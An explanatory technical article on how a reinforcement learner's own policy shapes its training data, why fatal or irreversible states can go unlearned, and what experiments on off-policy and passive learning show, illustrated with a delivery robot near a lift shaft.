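# How a learning agent's behaviour determines its training data, and why fatal states can go unlearned

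## How an agent gathers its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores in future. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play video games, controllers for robots and, more recently, large language models.

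Many other kinds of machine learning start from examples that somebody collected beforehand. A reinforcement learner collects its own by acting, so it has data only about the situations it gets into. Often this only makes learning slower, because a learner that has missed something good can go back later and find it. But some situations can't be reversed. The learner has no experience of them until it enters one, and then it may be unable to use that experience.

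### The basic terms

The learner is an *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery charge), the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

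A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The rule may be deterministic or random ("left with probability 0.9, right with probability 0.1"). The *return* is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of what it would count for now.

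A *value estimate* is the agent's current guess at the return that will follow from a state, or from taking a particular action there. In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with one estimate for every state and action. Larger problems need *function approximation*, in which a model such as a neural network computes the estimates. The model's parameters are shared across states, so learning about one state also changes the estimates for others.

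Many tasks divide into *episodes*, such as single games or runs through a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state. A *reset* then returns the agent to a starting state, and the next episode begins regardless of how the last one ended. Other tasks continue without being divided into episodes.

### A delivery robot

Suppose that a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office, trip after trip, and chooses between two routes each time. The detour is safe and earns a reward of 1. The shortcut is quicker and earns 2, but it runs past an open lift shaft, and with probability 0.001 the robot falls in. The designers score a fall at −10,000. The true average reward of the shortcut is therefore

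$$0.999 \times 2 + 0.001 \times (-10{,}000) = -8.002,$$

or about −8, against 1 for the detour. The shortcut is much the worse route, even though it pays double on 999 trips in 1,000.

The shaft is a *fatal state*, one from which the agent cannot return to normal operation. The theoretical literature also calls this a *trap*. The stretch of corridor beside the shaft is a *danger state*, which is only a step or so away from a fatal state.

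The robot now learns by keeping one value estimate for each route, both starting at 0. After every trip, it moves the estimate for the route it took one tenth of the way towards the reward it received. (Discounting plays no part because each estimate covers a single trip.) On the first trip the two estimates tie, the robot happens to take the detour, and the estimate for the detour rises to 0.1. A robot that always followed its highest estimate would now take the detour for ever. To avoid settling so early, most learners choose some actions at random. A common method, *epsilon-greedy* exploration, follows the highest estimate most of the time and picks an action at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If the robot picks at random on the second trip, takes the shortcut and arrives safely, the estimate for the shortcut rises to 0.2. From the third trip on, the robot prefers the shortcut,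 and its records fill up with shortcut trips.

The robot has now completed one full loop. It acted, recorded the result, updated an estimate and then acted differently, which changed the data it would receive next. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described the same loop in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which a neural network learned to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They observed that if the network rates "move left" highest, samples from the left-hand side of the screen will dominate its training data, which will shift to the right-hand side if "move right" becomes the highest-rated action. They warned that this feedback could leave the network stuck with poor parameters or make the parameters diverge. Their agent began by acting entirely at random, and $\varepsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play.

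Supervised learning has no such loop. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs works through a set of labelled photographs. Mistaking a cat for a dog does not change which photograph it sees next, because the examples come from a distribution that the model does not affect. The label also gives the correct answer, whatever the program guessed. The robot gets less information. When it receives a reward of 1 for the detour, it learns nothing about what the shortcut would have brought.

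### Which states the data contain

The *visitation distribution* puts a number on how often an agent reaches each state when it follows a given policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, define the discounted form for a policy $\pi$ as

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

Here $\Pr(s_t = s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The weight $\gamma^t$ makes early steps count for more, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the distribution sum to 1. Equivalently, $d_\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time spent in $s$ by a process that follows the policy with probability $\gamma$ at each step and otherwise jumps back to the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the jump happens about once in 100 steps. The jump exists only in the calculation, so a real robot that falls down the shaft is not returned to the start.

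The distribution matters because it settles how good a policy is. As Liu and colleagues show, the policy's expected reward (in its normalised, discounted form) equals

$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,r(s,a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for doing so. A state with $d_\pi(s) = 0$ drops out of the sum, however terrible the reward there may be.

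For the robot the calculation is short. Count each trip as one step, and let there be only two states, the depot and the shaft, with no way out of the shaft. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ falls with probability $p = 0.001q$ on each trip. The chance that the robot is in the shaft after $t$ trips is $1-(1-p)^t$, and the sum works out at

$$d(\text{shaft}) = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}.$$

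With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaft's visitation probability is about 0.09 for a robot that always takes the shortcut. This is a share of time, and it reflects one fall and a long stay because the robot cannot get out. A robot that prefers the detour but picks a route at random on one trip in ten takes the shortcut on one trip in twenty, which lowers the probability to about 0.005.

If a robot always takes the detour, $q = 0$ and the visitation probability of the shaft is exactly zero. This holds for every discount factor and any number of trips, so more deliveries would never add a record of a fall. (If the robot sometimes takes the shortcut, the probability is positive, though a finite set of trips may still contain no fall.) The detour-only robot's estimate for the shortcut stays at its last value. If the robot never tried the shortcut, that estimate is still 0, which is wrong by eight points.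 The robot is choosing the best route, but its data don't show why the shortcut is bad.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, use an unnormalised version of the same quantity, the expected discounted number of visits to a state. They remark that what a policy would do in states where this number is zero is unimportant, since the agent will almost surely never be there. That is true while the policy stays fixed, but learning changes the policy, and an action that made no difference under the old policy may matter under the new one.

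### Fresh data and stored data

*On-policy* data come from the policy being trained, while *off-policy* data come from any other policy, such as an earlier version of the agent, a different controller, or a human. In on-policy learning, each update uses only fresh data from the agent's most recent policy, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). The training distribution is therefore that policy's visitation distribution, so once the robot has settled on the detour, every new batch consists of detours.

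Off-policy data loosen this tie, within limits. Liu and colleagues study how to judge one policy from data that another policy gathered, which is useful in fields such as medicine, where trying out a new policy is costly or risky. Their method weights each record by the new policy's probability of visiting that state divided by the old policy's. In one of their examples, the states form a ring, and one policy moves mostly clockwise while the other moves mostly anticlockwise. Both policies visit every state equally often, so data from either work well for judging the other, after a correction for their different actions. Because the method divides by the old policy's probability of visiting a state, it assumes that this probability is above zero everywhere. This kind of requirement is called *coverage*, and it means that the data must put some probability on the states that matter. Records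 from a robot that only ever took the detour have no coverage of the shaft, and reweighting them cannot add it.

Off-policy data most often comes from the agent's own past. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes that the simplest agents that learn as they go discard each experience after a single update. A *replay buffer* instead stores past experiences for the learner to train on. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent one million frames and trained on random samples of 32. Each experience could then contribute to many updates. Random sampling also made the examples in each update less alike than consecutive frames would be, and the training data came from a mix of many past behaviours rather than just the latest one.

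The age of the stored data depends on the buffer's capacity and how often the agent updates its policy. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues describe the typical buffer as circular, with each new transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) replacing the oldest. With the usual capacity of one million transitions and one update every four steps, the oldest transition in the buffer comes from a policy 250,000 updates back. They treat age as a rough measure of how far off-policy the data are, since an agent that cycles through a few policies may have old data that match its current behaviour. Replacing the oldest data first also eventually removes the record of a rare accident, which is one way a learner can forget a danger.

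Replay is now also used for language models. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) mixes fresh answers from the current model with stored ones, and deletes stored answers past a set age. It limits their age rather than their number because the age of the answers in a fixed-size buffer would vary with the model and the difficulty of the questions.

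A buffer cannot add states that the agent never visited. Laroche and colleagues show that one can treat data from a sequence of $N$ policies, one per episode, as if they came from a single policy that picks one of the $N$ at random before each episode. The visitation distribution of this mixture is the average of the $N$ policies' distributions. If all $N$ versions of the robot took the detour, the average for the shaft is zero.

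### Three meanings of "fatal"

Researchers write about agents that die, crash or fail in at least three different situations, which leave the learner with quite different data.

In a *simulated death*, the episode ends and the simulator starts another. When the Atari agent loses its game, the emulator begins a new one, and the losing move goes into the replay buffer with everything else. This ending is not strictly fatal, because the reset returns the agent to normal operation and the agent can learn from the loss. A simulated delivery robot can fall down the shaft a thousand times and learn from every fall. Experimenters often use simulated deaths as a stand-in for real ones, even though a real death doesn't give the agent data it can learn from.

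*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models resets as a fixed chance, at each step, that someone returns the agent to a starting state, and points out that most algorithms in effect assume this chance is large. The paper suggests that for a machine in the real world, it may be reasonable to arrange a reset every few hours to few days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that natural open-world settings provide no reset mechanism at all, and that removing resets has led to failure on challenging tasks.

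*Loss of the learner* occurs when the agent does not survive the event. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study environments that need not restart. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, but suggest it could mean that all future rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards. Either way, the learner cannot use what it learned, although another robot might if it received the record of the fall. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes this case by assuming a *communicating* environment (papers often say *ergodic*), in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "every mistake can be recovered from". *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) rejects the assumption for most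 physical systems, on the grounds that they would break before exploring to any reasonable extent.

The last possibility is that the agent survives but does *irreversible harm* to the world. *Leave no Trace* (2017) includes simulated tasks in which an arm can knock a puck out of its workspace and a walking figure can jump off a cliff. Neither event ends the episode, so the agent remains in the resulting state until it calls for a reset from outside. Until then, the arm can gather data only about a workspace with no puck in it. The agent may also be unaware of the harm. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot that knocks an important object off a table and may not know that it has reached a state it cannot undo. The same could happen if the delivery robot stayed on the floor but tipped its parcel down the shaft. It could continue making trips, and its records would show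 a normal delivery unless somebody had written a reward that registers missing parcels.

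## Why the assumption of a fixed training distribution fails

Most of machine learning relies on a guarantee that good results in training will carry over to use. This guarantee holds when training examples and later examples come from the same distribution. A reinforcement learner breaks this condition every time it changes its policy, so gaps in a robot's records matter more than they would if the guarantee held.

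### What a supervised guarantee promises

*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the guarantee with a textbook game. A rectangle lies hidden in the plane, and the learner can test any point to see whether it is inside. Suppose the learner tests an $n \times n$ grid of points covering a fixed square, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains every point found to be inside. Each side is off by at most one grid spacing, so the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But if part of the hidden rectangle extends beyond the square, a finer grid will never reveal that part.

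The general theory, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, replaces the grid with random examples. They must come independently from a distribution $D$, which can be anything so long as it stays fixed. If the learner picks a model $h$ from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ after seeing $n$ examples, and errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{error on } D \;\le\; \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

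With a million candidate models, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.03. A model that errs on 2% of its training examples will therefore err on at most about 5% of new ones.

This inequality is about the average error over $D$. A model could be wrong about every example of a kind that makes up a thousandth of $D$, and its average error would rise by only 0.001. If the later examples come from another distribution, the inequality doesn't apply.

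### Why the guarantee does not carry over to a new policy

An old policy gathers the data, and the learner fits its estimates to them. At best, the guarantee keeps $\sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\,\text{err}(s)$ small, where $\text{err}(s)$ is the size of the error in state $s$. The learner then uses the estimates to choose a new policy, and the sum that matters becomes $\sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\,\text{err}(s)$, which has the same errors but different weights. The weights don't change at random, because the learner moves towards actions with high estimates, and some estimates are high only because they are wrong. The delivery robot, for example, switched to the shortcut when it estimated the shortcut's value at 0.2 and the true value was about −8.

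Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for what a change of policy does to performance. Researchers call it the *performance difference lemma*. Let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the old policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it is to take that action once, and then go back to the old policy, than to follow the old policy all along:

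$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Now let the new policy run, and add up the discounted advantages along its path. Averaged over the randomness in the environment, the total is the same as that of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - V(s_0).$$

The value terms cancel in pairs. Step 0 contributes $+\gamma V(s_1)$, step 1 contributes $-\gamma V(s_1)$, and so on, until only $-V(s_0)$ is left. Write $J$ for a policy's expected discounted return from the start, this time without the normalising factor $(1-\gamma)$. On average the right-hand side is then $J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old})$. On the left, the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to the new policy's visitation distribution, apart from a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

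$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{new}},\,a\sim \text{new}}\big[A(s,a)\big].$$

The advantages are those of the old policy, but the average is over the states that the *new* policy visits, and the learner has no data from that distribution yet.

To see how much this can matter, give the delivery robot a second choice once it has entered the corridor. It can keep to the wall, which is slow but safe and makes the trip worth 1.5. Or it can cut along the edge of the shaft, which is the old gamble, worth −8.002 on average. The old policy takes the detour, worth 1, and would keep to the wall if it ever entered the corridor. The new policy takes the shortcut and cuts along the edge. (With function approximation, training on records from the depot alone can cause this by accident.)

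For a single trip without discounting, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears and the advantages add up. At the depot, the shortcut has an advantage of $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, because the old policy would then keep to the wall. In the corridor, the edge has an advantage of $-8.002 - 1.5 = -9.502$. The new policy passes through both places, so the change is $0.5 - 9.502 = -9.002$, which is the difference between $-8.002$ and $1$. If the learner averages over the states that the old policy visited, the average leaves out the corridor and the update looks like an improvement of 0.5.

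If the policy changes little enough, the old distribution closely approximates the new one. But the performance gap between the current policy and the best one depends on the states that the best policy visits, a problem Kakade and Langford call a "measure mismatch". A learner may therefore find nothing left to gain in its own data while large gains remain elsewhere. In one of their examples, which has two states, $i$ and $j$, the learner at first spends 80% of its time in $i$ and 20% in $j$. Learning in $i$ makes it more likely to stay there, so it visits $j$ less and learns more slowly what to do in $j$. The share of time in $j$ falls as low as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays on a long plateau. They computed this for an idealised learner with exact gradients. A learner that relied on samples would, at the lowest point, visit $j$ about once in ten million steps.

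### How far a small change can move the data

A cautious learner might change its policy only slightly, in the hope that its data will then change only slightly too. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on the change. They measure the distance between two distributions by *total variation* (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In these terms their result is

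$$\text{TV}(d_{\text{new}}, d_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\big[\text{TV}(\text{new},\text{old})[s]\big],$$

where the right-hand side averages how differently the two policies act in the states that the old one visits. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single different action can put the agent on a different path for the rest of the run, and with discounting the rest of the run counts for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

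At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99. If the new policy acts differently 1% of the time, the bound on the shift is 0.99, so almost all of the visitation distribution could move.

Whether it does move that far depends on the environment, and fatal states come close to the worst case. Take a robot that has always stayed clear of the shaft, and let a new policy drive straight into it with probability $\delta$ on each trip. The formula for the shaft's visitation probability, with $p = \delta$, gives the exact shift:

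| Chance of driving into the shaft, per trip | Upper bound on the shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 (the formula gives 9.9) | 0.91 |

If the robot could climb out and resume work on the next trip, a $\delta$ of 0.001 would shift the distribution by only about 0.001. Because the fall is permanent, the shift is about ninety times larger.

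Achiam and colleagues also derive a floor under the new policy's performance that uses only the old policy's states:

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}},\,a\sim\text{new}}\left[A(s,a) - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\text{TV}(\text{new},\text{old})[s]\right].$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty on each unit of policy change is $198\,\epsilon$. They note that penalties this steep would allow only small steps, so in practice they use a *trust region*, a fixed limit on how far each update may move the policy. With their experimental settings ($\gamma = 0.995$ and a limit of 0.01 on the average divergence between the two policies), the guarantee for a plain trust-region update still permits a loss of about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$. They report that such updates usually improve performance, so the typical case is much better than the worst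 case.

The quantity $\epsilon$ is more of a problem for a learner near a fatal state. It is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in *any* state, including states that the old policy never reached. For the robot with the two choices, $\epsilon$ is 9.502. This value comes from the corridor, and the old data contain no evidence of it.

### Density ratios and overlap

The weight that Liu and colleagues give to each state in old data is the *density ratio*

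$$w(s) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)},$$

and multiplying each state's error by $w(s)$ turns an average under the old policy into an average under the new one. If $w(s)$ never exceeds some number $M$, the new policy's average error is at most $M$ times the error on the old data.

The robot that prefers the detour but explores on one trip in ten visits the shaft with a probability of about 0.005, compared with 0.09 for a robot that always takes the shortcut. The ratio is about 18, so an error about the shaft counts 18 times as much for the second robot. If the first robot explores on only one trip in a hundred, the ratio rises to about 180. If it never explores, its probability of visiting the shaft is zero and the ratio is infinite, so no value of $M$ works. A perfect score on the old data is then compatible with an error of any size about the shaft.

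The same ratio limits how far a finished policy can fall short of the best one. Suppose a learner stops when no change of policy would gain more than $\epsilon$ on average over the states in its own data. Kakade and Langford show that its policy then falls short of the best one by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest density ratio between the best policy's states and its own. They propose starting runs from many different states, so that none is too rare. They note that this assumes much more than "irreversible" experience, in which the agent follows one path and cannot be reset.

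Even where the ratio is finite, estimates of it can be very inaccurate. The older method weights a whole run by multiplying the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities at every step. If the old policy chose each action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, each step contributes a factor of 1.2, and a run of 100 steps gets a weight of about 83 million. A few such runs dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues named this problem the "curse of horizon", which is why their method weights states instead of whole runs.

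State ratios can also grow without limit, as Mehrabi and Wager (2024) show with a queue in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*. Suppose customers arrive at half the rate at which a server can handle them, and a new policy raises this to 60%. In the standard model of such a queue, the density ratio for a queue of length $n$ is $0.8 \times 1.2^n$, which is about 5 for ten customers and about 7,300 for fifty. Mehrabi and Wager cap the largest ratios, which adds some bias but keeps rare records from dominating the estimate. They prove that the estimate still converges to the correct value as the data grow, provided that very large ratios are rare enough.

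### Compounding errors in imitation

The same mismatch arises in *imitation learning*, where a program learns by copying an expert. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the expert's records as ordinary labelled examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. The training data therefore come from the expert's visitation distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when the trained program acts, its own actions affect which states it meets, and these may differ from those the expert met.

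Suppose that the copy errs with probability $e$ per step in the states that the expert visits, and that a run lasts $T$ steps. If mistakes had no consequences, the copy would make about $eT$ of them. But after one mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training says nothing about what to do, and in the worst case it goes on erring to the end. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs up to $T - t$ further steps. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives a cost of about

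$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t) \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to about 5. The formal bound on the extra cost is $eT^2$, and in some problems the cost does grow with the square of $T$.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In each later round, the current copy performs the task, the expert labels every state the copy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the next copy is trained on these examples and all the earlier ones. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor copy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit.

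One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly identical and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the data therefore had no examples of what to do right next to one. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess to help predict the next letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of each input depended on the program's own guesses, so there was less mismatch between training and use for DAgger to correct.

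DAgger's guarantee is weaker when a mistake can be fatal. The extra cost is about $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error on the learner's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can soon get back on course, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the wrong action sends the robot down a lift shaft, the expert can't recover, $u$ is as large as the cost of the rest of the run, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. The racing game avoided this by putting the kart back on the track after every fall, so the copy could make its mistakes and have them labelled. With a real vehicle, the first such mistake might destroy it and end the training. DAgger also treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad, which *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret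 Learning* (2014) criticises using the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff.

Later theory shows that the $T^2$ result is less general than it once seemed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the copy's shortfall relative to the expert can grow only in proportion to $T$, without any further help from the expert. They train with the logarithmic loss, which is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something the expert did. Their result for deterministic experts assumes that one set of parameters serves every time step and that some model in the learner's class matches the expert exactly. More demonstrations then reduce the chance that the copy leaves the expert's path at any point in a run. The theorem does not imply that the copy gets any better at recovering once it has left. In their experiments on a simulated walking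 robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse with longer runs.

The assumption of an exact match may matter a great deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning's errors grew strongly with the length of the run, while DAgger's grew less. It attributes the difference from Foster and colleagues' experiments to models that could not represent the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert is stable and the system appears harmless. It contrasts this with discrete actions, for which the growth is at most polynomial.

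Robotics researchers still treat the problem as real. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured what happened after an error in controllers that learn by imitation and commit to several actions at a time. The error reliably died away in few states, and where the measurements were clear, it often grew. The paper recommends explicitly training robots on deviations they must recover from, much as DAgger does.

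### Two meanings of "non-stationary"

Data are *non-stationary* when their distribution changes over time. This can happen because the environment changes. Sun and colleagues give the examples of wear, shifting payloads and changing terrain. It can also happen when the environment stays the same, because a change in the policy changes the data.

Mehrabi and Wager formally define a fixed environment as one where the chances of each reward and each next state, given the current state and action, are the same at every time step. The delivery robot's building meets this condition. When the robot switches from the detour to the shortcut, its records change completely, but the shaft is as dangerous as before.

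Whether the robot should keep old data depends on whether the environment or only the policy has changed. If the caretaker puts a door on the lift shaft, a record of an earlier fall is out of date, and the robot should discard it. If only the policy has changed, the record is still correct, but the current policy would produce one like it more or less often than the old policy did. A buffer that deletes its oldest entries will eventually delete the record in either case.

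Holding the policy fixed is one way to distinguish drift caused by the agent's learning from drift caused by changes in the environment. Once the agent has settled into a routine, a fixed policy in a fixed environment yields data with a steady distribution, so any further drift must come from the environment. While the agent is learning, both kinds of drift can occur at once.

Even a fixed policy does not produce the independent examples that the supervised guarantee requires, because each state follows from the last. *Not All Transitions Matter* (Basnet, 2026) gives some idea of how much the records overlap. Basnet trained agents on five simulated tasks with PPO, a common on-policy method, and left out a random share of the records at each update. These agents matched the reward of agents trained on all the records, and Basnet found that leaving out about a quarter worked best.

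### Targets that move

So far only the inputs have shifted. In many reinforcement learning methods the labels shift as well. The robot in the first example waited for the outcome of a trip and moved its estimate towards that. In a long task the full return may take thousands of steps to arrive, so most learners use a shortcut called *bootstrapping*. They move the estimate for a state towards

$$r + \gamma V(s'),$$

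the reward just received plus the discounted *estimate* for the next state.

Suppose that a move from the depot to the corridor earns zero reward and the estimated value of the corridor is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the depot is 9.9. The robot then has some bad experiences in the corridor, and the corridor's estimated value drops to −50. The building and the stored record of the move have not changed, but the target computed from that record is now −49.5. In supervised learning, by contrast, a photograph of a cat keeps its label throughout training.

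With a neural network, the estimate and its target usually come from the same parameters, as Basnet notes, so any update to the estimate can also change the target. A common remedy is a *target network*, a copy of the network that the learner uses only to compute targets and refreshes from time to time. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes its purpose as slowing down the moving target. The targets then stay fixed between refreshes, although they are still estimates.

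Bootstrapping also spreads errors from states the agent has not visited to states it has. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the target uses the highest estimate among all the actions available in the next state, including those the agent has never tried. Suppose the robot has stood at the edge of the shaft but never stepped off. Its estimate for stepping off may still be 0, its initial value. If its estimates for the other actions there are slightly negative because the corridor is slow, the target uses the 0. This makes the edge look better than it is, and later updates spread this error back to the corridor and the depot, where the robot has plenty of data.

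## Experiments on how much it matters who gathers the data

At the edge of the shaft, the robot overrated an action it had never tried. If a robot acts on such an estimate, it discovers the error, though it may be damaged in the process. A program that trains on another robot's records may never discover it, because the other robot may have had no reason to try that action. Several experiments measure how much this difference matters by separating learning from data gathering.

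### Two learners and one stream of data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) based their design on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In the machine version, called *tandem* learning, an active agent plays a game and learns from it as usual. A passive agent with the same network design and learning rule trains on the same batches of data in the same order. The two networks start from different random weights, and only the active agent's moves produce training data. The passive agent plays only when the experimenters test it, and it doesn't learn from those games.

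Both agents used Double DQN, a refinement of the Atari learner that Mnih and colleagues built. The active agent took 200 million steps in each game, and Ostrovski and colleagues tested both agents after every million steps. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. An earlier group had noticed this failure, which Ostrovski and colleagues named the *tandem effect*. They also found it in small control tasks and with a second, larger type of agent.

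The passive agent can fail because each record gives only the result of the action the active agent took. The two networks gave similar values to those actions, but agreed less about the other actions. After 100 million steps, they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average across the games. A passive agent in control of the game would therefore soon do things that its training data barely cover. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

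Disagreement does less harm where moves have few lasting consequences. Pong was one of the few games in which the passive agent did well. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that it has only three actions and that in many of its states no action has irreversible effects.

### What the controls rule in and out

Bootstrapping seemed a likely cause of the performance gap between the passive and active agents, since it spreads errors from untried actions to familiar states. To test this, the experimenters used the active agent's network to compute the training targets for both agents. The passive agent then no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but the performance gap shrank only a little. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

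Another control removed the difference in starting weights. The experimenters trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original, then trained the copy on data from the frozen agent's continued play. Although the copy started as a good player and the data came from its own starting policy, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the experimenters replaced Q-learning with ordinary regression on the returns that the frozen agent actually received. The regression's prediction error on the frozen agent's data fell, but the estimates for rarely taken actions drifted. Some rose above those for other actions, and the copy began to choose the rarely taken actions.

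Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse. A better optimiser helped both agents but left the gap between them unchanged. The passive agent's network was clearly large enough, because the active agent's was the same size. When the passive network instead learned to reproduce all the active network's values, including those for actions not taken, the gap became much smaller and in some games disappeared. The gap also closed when the passive agent trained only its last layer and took the other four from the active agent.

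Changes to the data had mixed results. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent chose more of its actions at random, so the data covered more of the alternatives. A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the decline. Making the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random made no substantial difference. The most effective change was to let the passive agent gather some of the data itself. Gathering 10–20% reduced the tandem effect substantially, and gathering half eliminated it.

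These controls suggest that the passive agents fail through a combination of too little data about some actions and a neural network's poor estimates for those actions. They do not show that learning from data gathered by another agent is impossible. The passive agents used an ordinary learning rule, without the safeguards that specialised methods use to stay close to well-covered actions. Ostrovski and colleagues, whose buffer held one million steps, also note that other researchers got good results by training on all 200 million steps of an agent's history.

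### Later versions of the experiment

*MAD-TD* (2024) found the same weakness in agents that gather their own data but train on it many times. Their value estimates were much less accurate for actions the current policy would take but had not yet taken than for held-out data from the same source as the training data. Adding a small amount of data from a learned model of the environment, with actions chosen by the current policy, stabilised training.

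*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy entirely on those predictions. Across 31 simulated tasks, agents trained on another agent's data commonly did worse than agents that gathered their own, whether they saw the data in the original order or had all of it from the start. One might have expected learning a world model to make an agent less dependent on who gathers the data, since the layout of a maze is the same for everybody.

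In a maze task, the median location along the active agent's final route had 650 visits in the training data. Along the routes of the two agents that learned from its data, the medians were 54.5 and 37, and both agents failed to reach the goal. The world model was inaccurate in places that the active agent had seldom visited, and the passive agents' policies exploited those errors because no real attempt exposed them. In some tasks, a large gap remained even when the passive agent used an exact copy of the active agent's world model throughout training.

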